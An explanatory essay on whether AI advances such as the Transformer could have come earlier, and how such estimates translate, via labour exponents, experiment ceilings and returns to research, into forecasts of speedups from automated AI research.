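# From "it could have been invented earlier" to forecasts of how much AI researchers would speed up AI progress

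## What it means to say an AI advance could have come earlier

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017) as a system for translating text. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), their larger model beat every earlier published system at translating English into German. For English to French, it beat all earlier single models with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best.

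Eight GPUs was a modest amount of hardware even in 2017, and people have since argued that someone could have built a Transformer years earlier. An *early-invention estimate* is a judgement that an advance could have come a stated number of years earlier than it did. The *delay* is the time between when an advance became feasible and when somebody made it.

Estimates of how much earlier an AI advance could have come also help forecast future progress. AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI systems, and predicting how much faster AI will then improve requires a view on what holds research back. Past advances are one source of evidence. Adding many AI systems that do research should speed up progress a great deal if AI advanced slowly because too few people were thinking about the right things, but much less if it advanced slowly because computers were too weak.

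### Written down, run, recognised

"It could have come earlier" can mean that someone could have written the method down, that the computers of the time could have run it, or that people would have seen it was useful. People arguing about the Transformer often shift from one of these claims to another.

*You Could've Invented Transformers*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, makes the case that someone could have written down the Transformer design earlier by sketching a route to it from much older methods. The route starts with n-grams, which predict the next word by counting how often short runs of words occur. Counting fails on combinations that have never occurred, so the next step gives every word a list of numbers, arranged so that evidence about "queen" also helps with "king". A neural network then learns those numbers and slides along the text to take in more than a few words at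 a time. The next step makes the weights the network uses to combine words depend on the words themselves. In the last big step, the network computes how relevant every other word in the passage is to each word, and uses those relevances to combine information from them. This is self-attention, the core of the Transformer. Older recurrent networks instead kept a running summary of the text, which tended to lose early details.

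The route is persuasive because each step fixes a visible defect in the one before. But the essay presents it as an imaginary history for teaching. The real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, and the move to self-attention is "the single trickiest step" even for a reader who knows where the route ends. One of the steps, a design called MLP-Mixer, dates from 2021, four years after the Transformer. Past advances look easier in hindsight than they were because people who know the answer also know which paths to skip.

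Whether old machines could have run the method is easier to test. In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll trained a Transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer designed in the 1970s. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) publicized the project. The model has 1,216 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while a modern one has billions, and it learns to reverse a string of eight digits. A first version would have needed about six and a half hours to train on the real machine. With hand-tuned settings and simplified arithmetic, dbrll cut that to five and a half minutes and fitted everything into 32 kilobytes of memory. So some kind of Transformer could have run four decades before 2017. But a few lines of ordinary code can also reverse eight digits, so someone watching in the 1970s would have had no reason to think the method could lead to translation or conversation.

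The blogger dynomight makes a more ambitious estimate, that a 2005 supercomputer could have trained GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, in about 41 days. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer). By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ of them a second. The estimate covers a single successful run by people who already know what to build, and leaves out the failed attempts that would have come first. Nobody in 2005 had the Transformer, or several of the training techniques that GPT-2 relied on. One of dynomight's readers also doubted that anyone could then have gathered the 40 gigabytes of text that GPT-2 learned from.

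Recognition is the easiest claim to overlook. As dynomight points out, language-model researchers around 2000 did not know what a good model would cost, how long it would take or how useful it would be. Suppose civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later our descendants have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text are enough to train a useful one. Would they build it with 2005 machines, or wait for better ones? dynomight calls the answer debatable but thinks they would build one sooner than we did. If so, part of our delay came from not knowing that a useful model was achievable.

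The benefit of a *compute-dependent advance* is small in small models and grows with scale, so its value can also be hard to see early on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks they displaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The paper estimates that the advantage was about 77 times at the computing levels of 2017. Someone who tried the Transformer earlier, on a weak machine, would have had less reason to drop the older design, though an eightfold saving would still have been hard to miss.

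The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same point to Ilya Sutskever, who worked on several of the field's best-known systems, in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel suggested that the Transformer did not become famous at once and that researchers adopted it as it was shown to work with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

### What a field can be short of

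A field is *idea-limited* when its main constraint is too few people thinking of and working out the right methods, and *compute-limited* when its main constraint is too little computing power for experiments and training. Much of the argument treats these as the only two options, so showing that the computers were good enough seems to prove that ideas were lacking.

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) lists four things that today's developers have and earlier ones lacked: better ideas, more training data, more efficient hardware, and more money to spend on hardware and data. Sutskever would add engineering, the work of getting an idea to run at all. BlueGene/L shows why ideas and hardware are not enough. The machine existed in 2005, but it had cost $290 million and its owners wanted it for nuclear weapons. A university group with a perfect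 description of GPT-2 would still have needed the training text, and either the money for a machine or the use of someone else's.

One shortage can also cause another. According to MIT FutureTech, faster computers would have produced impressive results earlier, and those results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted researchers and investors. Large collections of digital text also became available only after cheap computers had put millions of people online. An idea can therefore be missing because computers were too weak ten years earlier, which makes it hard to separate how much of a delay was due to ideas and how much to compute.

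### Research, software and feedback

AI research repeats a cycle in which someone thinks of a change to a model or its training, writes the code, tests the change (usually on a small model first), studies the results and decides whether to include it in the next large training run. The thinking, coding and planning are *research labour*, whether people or AI systems do them. The computing power used to test the ideas is *experiment compute*.

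Companies also use computing power to train the final model, to serve it to customers and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that do the research. Writers sometimes use "compute" to mean different parts of this total, so two forecasts that both hold compute fixed may be holding different things fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, uses "compute" in its economic model only for the power that runs automated researchers, while other authors mean the power used for training or experiments.

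*Software progress* is improvement in AI from better algorithms, training methods and data, with hardware held fixed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in an Epoch AI newsletter, measures it by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If matching last year's result now takes a tenth of the computing power, software has improved tenfold. One of the essay's examples is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, but the newsletter carries its writers' own views. The essay's best guess is that software now improves about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, and its author suspects that much of the gain comes from better data.

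The size of such an advance is different from its delay, although people state both in years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the Transformer was worth nearly two years of the field's algorithmic progress at its usual pace. That estimate does not measure how late the Transformer came, if it was late at all.

A *speedup* is how many times faster progress runs than at a stated reference pace. With a speedup of three, one year brings three years' worth of progress. Forecasts of large speedups usually involve a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software and so accelerates AI progress without more hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce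 produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software matters more than chips here because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

### From the past to the forecast

People who reason from past delays to future speed seldom write out the steps. Reconstructed, the inference runs roughly like this:

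1. An important advance was feasible years before anyone made it.
2. Through those years the machines, data and money were adequate, and the missing ingredient was someone to think of the method and work it out.
3. AI research today is short of the same ingredient, so other feasible advances are still waiting.
4. Automated researchers would supply that ingredient in enormous quantity, and progress would speed up accordingly.

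Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using historical evidence. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, at running costs like today's, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies now employ. They argue that this might matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is plausible, but adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it. A company with a tenth of its staff might leave many of its computers idle, whereas if it had ten times the staff, people might have to wait to use them.

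The historical version depends heavily on what "feasible" means in its opening step. If someone could have written the method down but no machine of the time could have run it, the delay is evidence of a shortage of compute. The harder case is a method that people could have run, but only at a size too small to be convincing. More researchers might then have produced the method and still lacked convincing evidence for it, or a few with better judgement might have trusted the small result and continued, in which case the shortage was of thinking. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson identifies whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as a key crux of the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

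What limits AI progress can also change. Sutskever thinks that researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them, and that the situation is now closer to the reverse, with more companies than ideas. If he is right, a delay from the 1990s is a poor guide to the late 2020s, and anyone who bases a forecast on it needs to argue that the same shortage still applies.

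The history of AI advances can be read in two broad ways. One is that good methods went undiscovered even though existing hardware could run them, as the modest hardware used for the Transformer suggests. If so, automated researchers would find the next ones much sooner. The other, which MIT FutureTech defends, is that many of the foundational ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s and had to wait for hardware that could run them. On either reading, the Transformer could have come earlier, but the readings differ on whether that would have taken more people working on the problem or more computing power.

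On the second reading, extra thinking eventually reaches a *ceiling*, the greatest speedup possible with unlimited research labour and everything else fixed. How low that ceiling is, or whether there is one, depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute may still limit it even after AI has taken over the thinking. If researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments, compute may limit progress much less.

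## How years of delay become a speedup figure

An early-invention estimate is a number of years, while a forecast of how much AI will accelerate its own development is a multiple of today's pace. Converting years into a multiple takes several assumptions, and the full reconstructed calculation has seven steps. The 2010 date for the Transformer is only an illustration.

1. Choose the date at which the advance became feasible, say 2010.
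2. Note the date at which it arrived, 2017.
3. Subtract to get the delay, seven years.
4. Decide how much of the delay came from a shortage of research labour, as opposed to data, machines or money.
5. Judge how far more labour would have shortened that part. Ten times as many researchers might have halved it, for example.
6. Extend that judgement to the much larger workforce that AI could supply.
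7. Allow for later advances being harder to find.

Historical records can establish only when an invention arrived. The date it became feasible depends on what "feasible" means, so two people can agree on all the facts and still choose dates years apart. The effect of extra labour is also a judgement, because nobody can rerun the 2010s with ten times as many researchers. A workforce of AI systems might be hundreds of times larger than today's research workforce, far outside the field's historical range.

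### One delay, two forecasts

Even people who agree on the seven years, and agree that more labour would have removed them, can reach very different forecasts.

Suppose hardware determines when each advance becomes feasible. Better chips make one new advance feasible every year, and researchers work out each one seven years later. In 2030 they are finishing the advance that became feasible in 2023, and seven more are waiting. If AI then supplies unlimited research labour, the seven waiting advances arrive at once. The field has then caught up with its hardware and goes back to one advance a year.

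The speedup in this case depends on the period measured. The first year brings eight years' worth of progress, seven from the waiting advances and one from the usual advance. The first ten years bring 17 years' worth, a speedup of 1.7, and over fifty years the speedup falls to 1.14. A forecast of "eight times faster" would therefore be right for the first year but far too high for the decade. A software intelligence explosion is also supposed to happen without new hardware. If chips stop improving, nothing new becomes feasible, and progress stops once researchers have used up the backlog.

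Now suppose that the computers were good enough all along, and that each advance takes seven years of thinking, which can start only after the previous advance is complete. If ten times as many researchers can do that thinking in three and a half years, the pace doubles for as long as the extra researchers keep working. Over seventy years, they would make twenty advances instead of ten.

A single advance that came seven years late is not enough to tell which of these worlds produced it. A series of delays would be more informative. When hardware sets the pace, the delay stays roughly constant because researchers make each advance about the same length of time after hardware makes it feasible. When thinking sets the pace and hardware keeps improving, the delays grow. If chips make one advance feasible each year and researchers need two years for each, the tenth advance comes ten years late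 and the twentieth comes twenty years late. In that case, extra labour would speed up progress until the backlog of feasible advances ran out, after which hardware would set the pace. The length of the faster period would depend on the size of the backlog, which can't be determined from an estimate for the Transformer alone.

### From ten times the researchers to nine hundred

A judgement about the effect of having ten times as many researchers can be extended to any number by assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power λ, the *labour exponent*. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the labour. This assumption suits the world in which thinking time limits each advance, since halving the time per advance there doubles the pace.

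If ten times as many researchers would have halved the delay, then 10 to the power λ equals 2, and λ is about 0.30. If they would have cut it to a third, λ is about 0.48. The forecast speedup is the amount of labour AI would supply, as a multiple of today's, raised to the power λ. A common figure for that multiple is 900, which comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, where interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine 30 copies of each of them thinking 30 times faster.

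| Ten times the researchers would have cut the delay to | λ | Speedup from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| three quarters | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| a half | 0.30 | 8 |
| a third | 0.48 | 26 |
| a fifth | 0.70 | 116 |

Half of seven years is three and a half years, and a third is about two years and four months. No historian could reliably tell which of the two a larger field would have needed, but choosing a third instead of a half more than triples the forecast. The extrapolation magnifies a fourteen-month error this much because a 900-fold increase is almost three tenfold increases, and the rule assumes that each has the same effect as the first.

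Some outside evidence suggests that λ is below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of research in general that found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time. Economists call this "stepping on toes" because researchers who work in parallel duplicate and obstruct one another's work. Whether the same λ can hold all the way to 900 is a separate question about how much research people or machines can do at once.

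The closest thing to a published version of this conversion is a LessWrong forum post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It estimates how much slower progress would be with less labour, and uses that to estimate how much faster it would be with more. It compares three hypothetical AI companies with the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp is a future company with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than the median at today's leading companies, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the world's best hundred, and fifty years. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. By the same reasoning, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about ten times faster, with a best guess of twenty.

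The guess about SlowCorp implies a value of λ. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its people, so it has 1/250 of the labour. If that makes it ten times slower, λ is about 0.42, ignoring differences in quality. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour, so the same λ would make it about 26 times faster, a little above the post's best guess.

Like Chan and colleagues' argument, this one assumes that adding labour speeds up progress as much as removing it slows progress down, and the post lists several reasons why that might not hold. One is that companies already balance spending on staff against spending on computers, so adding staff may help much less than cutting staff hurts, just as a wheat field yields far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. The post replies that the computing used in AI research has grown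 more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research evidently works across a huge range of proportions. This is good evidence that research doesn't depend on a narrow balance between staff and computing, but weaker evidence about labour, because the number of researchers grew over the same years.

The post also describes hypothetical aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans, have only researchers at the level of our median ones, and own the same computers. To them, a company like NormalCorp would seem as astonishing as an automated company seems to us. If humans have no reason to think their own speed and skill are at a special point, they should expect the next step up to help about as much as the last. This argument is persuasive for someone who knows nothing about the current state of research. Direct evidence could change that. For example, evidence that researchers at AI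 companies already spend much of their time waiting for computers would be a reason to expect less from the next step.

### The part of a step that thinking cannot shorten

The λ rule has no upper limit, so enough labour produces any speedup at all. Real research also involves waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose that an advance takes four years of thinking and then one year of experiments that nobody can avoid or hurry. Unlimited labour reduces the thinking to nothing, but the advance still takes a year instead of five, so the ceiling is a speedup of 5. In general,

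ceiling = (thinking + experiment) / experiment.

If thinking runs ten times faster, the advance takes 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 years, and the speedup is 5/1.4, or about 3.6. That is already most of the available gain.

The ceiling also changes the speedup implied by a judgement about past researchers. Suppose again that ten times as many researchers would have cut the time for this advance from five years to two and a half. The year of experiments remains, so the thinking would have shrunk from four years to one and a half. If the λ rule applies only to the thinking, 900 times the labour gives an overall speedup of 4.1, where the simple rule gave 8. If ten times the researchers would have cut the five years to a third, the speedup is 4.9 instead of 26. The year of unavoidable experiments therefore reduces the gap between the two forecasts from a factor of more than three to about 1.2.

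Under these assumptions, how much of a past delay was waiting matters more than the exact value of λ. The speedup would be capped at 10 if six months of the five years were unavoidable experiment, and at 2 if two and a half years were. An early-invention estimate gives only the total delay, not how much of it was waiting.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about research in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) describes a model by Benjamin Jones in which the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the example, AI does four fifths of the work ten times faster, and the remaining fifth is a complete bottleneck. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying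 to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

The ceiling can rise, though, because progress improves tools and methods as well as adding labour. Trammell points out that better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let engineers run tests side by side. In *Slow corporations*, better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need by the time AutomatedCorp exists. It could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 H100s, a type of AI chip. Experiments that unavoidably take a year today might later take a month, if researchers could learn what they needed from smaller runs. The ceiling of 5 therefore applies to a single advance made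 with the tools available at the time, and a long series of advances might be sped up by more.

### Why a fast start may not last

All the figures so far describe the *initial* speedup, when the extra labour first arrives. Whether progress then gets faster still or slows down again depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists usually study this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software, and so does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of their work:

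growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ has the same meaning as before. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they do not get harder, and if β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, r. When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

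Whether r is above or below 1 matters once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling software quality then doubles research labour, because the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

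For example, suppose that software quality doubles every 26 weeks before automation, that λ is 0.48, and that AI then supplies 900 times the labour. The pace jumps 26-fold, to about one doubling a week. From there the two exponents take over:

- With β at 0.96, r is 0.5. Progress slows steadily and is back to its old pace after about 75 weeks. By then software has improved about 900-fold, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace.
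- With β at 0.24, r is 2. Progress keeps accelerating, and the equation reaches infinite software quality in about six weeks.

The initial speedup is 26 in both cases. An early-invention estimate is evidence about λ, because it concerns what more people could have done at a given time. It contains almost no information about β, because estimating β would require a long record of how much effort successive advances needed. So we could not tell from even a perfectly measured delay whether a software intelligence explosion would follow. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Automation can matter even if r is below 1, since the example's 900-fold improvement in about a year and a half would be enormous.

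Infinite quality in six weeks is a sign that the equation is being used outside the range where it is reliable. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Forecasters now apply it to research labour that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, and its simple form assumes that research needs no experiments. Ho and Whitfill add that r mainly determines long-run behaviour, so it is a poor guide to the first months after automation, when λ and the ceiling matter most.

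### Measuring the loop

The simple version of the feedback loop also assumes that software twice as good is worth exactly twice as many researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop that assumption. They ask when AI progress would undergo *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that it keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, that happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

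- the return to research, which is r under another name;
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1, based on estimates that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests of AI systems. One point on it is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They use past models to estimate how many points a given gain in efficiency is worth. From these, they find that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

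Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times more productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself over this period. They also think it is getting stronger, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise.

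The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Their own list of evidence includes an estimate that software now improves tenfold a year. Replacing threefold with tenfold, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so the 9% would be high enough. This is probably too generous, because it pairs a recent figure for software with older figures for research inputs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs have been rising quickly too.

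An acceleration can also end, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In one version of the model, training needs two algorithms and AI improves only one of them. The total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses. As the improved one comes to need very little, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and progress stalls, by the same arithmetic as in the year of experiments. Some algorithms are also close to natural limits. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double the code's efficiency.

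An appendix to the paper starts from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. In the extreme case, better algorithms improve AI only when there is enough training compute to use them, so with fixed compute, progress would eventually stop, as in the example where hardware made each advance feasible. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, and find them. Past delays all come from a period of rapidly growing compute, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

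Of the three numbers in the calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find the response of research effort to AI capability hardest to measure, and they have "almost no evidence" for it. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the "most uncertain relationship" in the model. They describe their calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

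A past delay can at best indicate what additional people would have achieved. A forecast about automation also requires an estimate of how many people a given AI system is equivalent to, which the history of human inventions does not provide. The 900 in the earlier example was an assumption about this number.

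## The case that AI was short of ideas and automated researchers would supply them

Belief propagation is a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, such as a patient's possible diseases and the symptoms each would cause. A program keeps a probability for every fact and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in 1982. In an online debate about AI timelines, one participant argued that it could have come much earlier, because computers were already good enough and nobody had thought of the method. The participant said that it would have run on a 1960s mainframe, or even on an abacus, and that since the 1800s social scientists had been collecting data it might have helped with.

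The participant who gave this example was arguing against a large speedup. They doubted that belief propagation would have come sooner if everyone had had plenty of computing power and AI assistants to write and debug their code, because engineering was not what delayed it. An advance that came late because nobody had thought of it therefore supports a high forecast only if automated researchers can have ideas. If they can only carry out other people's ideas, the same delay is a reason to expect less from them.

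Radford Neal, a statistician, then pointed out that belief propagation had been invented around 1960. Robert Gallager published it in 1962 as a way of decoding error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so the receiver can repair damage. In 1996 Neal recognised that Gallager's method and Pearl's were the same, and published on the subject with David MacKay.

This changes what the example is evidence for. The sceptic thought the delay was about twenty years and was caused by the lack of the idea. According to Neal, the idea arrived almost as soon as a mainframe could run it, and 34 years then passed before he made the connection. Another participant added that neither inventor had the whole idea at first. Gallager had an approximate method for one kind of problem and did not notice that it worked on many others. Pearl saw the general problem but wanted exact answers, which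 restricted him to networks without loops. The breakthrough was to use the approximate method on the general problem, as Pearl eventually did.

Neal took the history as a sign that AI could speed up research just by linking known ideas. The other participant imagined a researcher in the 1960s with a probability problem and an unlimited supply of AI readers. Each would read one paper and report whether it might help, and one would have found Gallager's without needing to be original. No university could have paid people to do that. This is a better argument for automated researchers than the sceptic's version of the story allowed, but it leaves out a step. Thousands of readers would also have reported papers that only looked promising, and someone would have had to pick out the right one.

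The same participant thought most AI breakthroughs were of this kind. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined learning by self-play, a method of searching through possible moves, and a type of neural network designed for images. Earlier game-playing programs had used all three, but combining them was new, as was the discovery that the combination worked extremely well. That discovery took a great deal of computing.

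The sceptic's final, narrower claim was that the feedback loop could stall if AI becomes less useful as research tasks move from grunt-work towards insight, and if automating insight itself takes insight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed both that AI would need a new paradigm before it could generate new paradigms and that very fast coding would be little help in finding one.

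In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the nearest thing to a direct test of whether AI would have had somebody else's idea sooner. They asked AI models of autumn 2026 to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models did poorly. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's benefit, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result about one technique, and a company relying on automated researchers would make far more attempts.

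### Three companies and a symmetry

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's comparison of three hypothetical companies, introduced in the previous section, does not depend on who has the ideas. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives each company ten million H100-years of computing, where an H100-year is one AI chip running for a year, so the number of chips per person varies enormously.

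| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company whose AI researchers think fifty times faster than people, so they experience fifty years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland attribute a factor of three of this speedup to AI systems being able to work around the clock.

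The argument treats the steps from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as symmetric. If the first step speeds up progress at least tenfold, the second should too, which gives a lower bound of roughly 10x, compared with the best guess of 20x. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping much at exactly the current level.

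Greenblatt and Lifland tried to make the two steps comparable. Because large teams waste more effort on coordination than small ones, Greenblatt and Lifland cut SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raised AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. They assumed that λ, the exponent on headcount, was 0.7 for the lower step and 0.3 for the upper one, which gives both changes about the same effect, a factor of a little over three. They also told readers to ignore the fact that AutomatedCorp could do a five-year training run in its fictional fifty years, because that advantage exists only in the thought experiment. If one week seems unfairly short for SlowCorp because people take time to get started, they suggested giving it two.

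One difference between the companies favours the sceptics. SlowCorp has lost every researcher above the median, while AutomatedCorp has many more researchers than NormalCorp, but its best are about as good as NormalCorp's best. If a few outstanding researchers produce most of the progress, losing them would slow progress more than having many more of them would speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this but kept the set-up, partly because it stays within the range of human ability and is easier to imagine.

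A general argument that labour is already close to its limit would have sounded just as convincing to the slower aliens from the previous section, and it would have been wrong in their case. Showing that our case is different takes evidence specific to our situation, and Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone could be confident of it without an experiment that varies the amount of labour. They accept that there is a limit, since a company that had done enough thinking would already know the best experiments to run and would gain nothing from more thinking. But they see no particular reason to believe we are near that point.

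### Companies adapt to the computers they have

A commenter on the post objected more specifically that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no sensible way to use them. It can't even do an ordinary large training run, because those take longer than a week. The commenter attributed this less to a shortage of labour than to AI companies having built all their methods around their actual ratio of people to chips, since those methods can't be changed quickly.

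The post's partial answer is that research computing grew ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the modern boom in neural networks, and 2025. Greenblatt and Lifland add that AI companies can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so companies haven't chosen today's level of labour as ideal.

The commenter accepted the growth figure but noted that the growth was gradual. It came to a little under fourfold a year over twelve or thirteen years, which gave the field time to adapt. If SlowCorp had always had few people and vast computing, its training runs would finish in a day, it would have automated much of the routine tuning that people now do, and it would have started earlier on models that use extra computing to reason for longer before they answer. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but much faster than a SlowCorp dropped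 into today's world.

SlowCorp is therefore slow both because it has less labour and because its methods are unsuitable. Only the shortage of labour is the opposite of AutomatedCorp's situation. AutomatedCorp has so much thinking time that it could soon redesign its own methods. The commenter tried to imagine a well-adapted SlowCorp but could not guess how fast it would be, and so got no intuition from the exercise.

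The objection weakens the evidence for the 10x floor without settling how fast AutomatedCorp would be. Suppose SlowCorp is ten times slower than NormalCorp, and unsuitable methods account for a factor of three. The labour shortage then accounts for a factor of 3.3. Repeating the previous section's calculation with that number lowers λ from 0.42 to about 0.22, and AutomatedCorp's speedup from 26 to between five and six, which is still a great acceleration but well below the floor.

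Another commenter accepted the general argument but leaned towards 10x over 20x, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Someone replied that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. They used an exponent of 0.4 for parallel workers, about the harshest they had heard of, and even then having fifty times as many people is equivalent to working about five times faster, while these researchers also think fifty times faster.

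### Progress between the breakthroughs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, makes a separate argument for fast progress that does not need AI to have great ideas. It answers the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice may matter most, by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas like the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parts for any given input) "arrive years apart". In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that kind of work, and staff report large productivity gains from it. So even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, each person can direct far more work than before, and the gains compound.

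On this view, it matters much less whether the Transformer could have been invented in 2010, because it is one of the rare ideas and most progress comes from elsewhere. Favaro and Clark also say that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. This is very different from saying that AI was limited by ideas. They reach a similar conclusion to Greenblatt and Lifland, but accept much of the argument that computing determines the speed of progress.

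How far incremental work can go without a new breakthrough then matters, and a made-up example shows how much. Suppose an idea worth two years of progress, about as much as the Transformer, arrives every eight years, and incremental work supplies the other six years' worth. AI then makes the incremental work ten times faster, but the rare ideas don't arrive any sooner.

- If incremental improvements never run out, eight years bring 62 years' worth of progress, a speedup of almost eight.
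- If each big idea supports only six years' worth of improvements, researchers use them up in under ten months and then wait for the next idea. Over the long run there is no speedup.

The truth is probably between these extremes. The closer it is to the second, the more the forecast depends on how soon the next big idea could arrive, which makes estimates of how early past ideas could have been invented matter again. Anthropic describes a version of this danger in one of its three scenarios for the future, in which more computing and data don't produce good research judgement and further progress requires something like a replacement for the Transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, mainly because none of the abilities it can measure has stopped improving.

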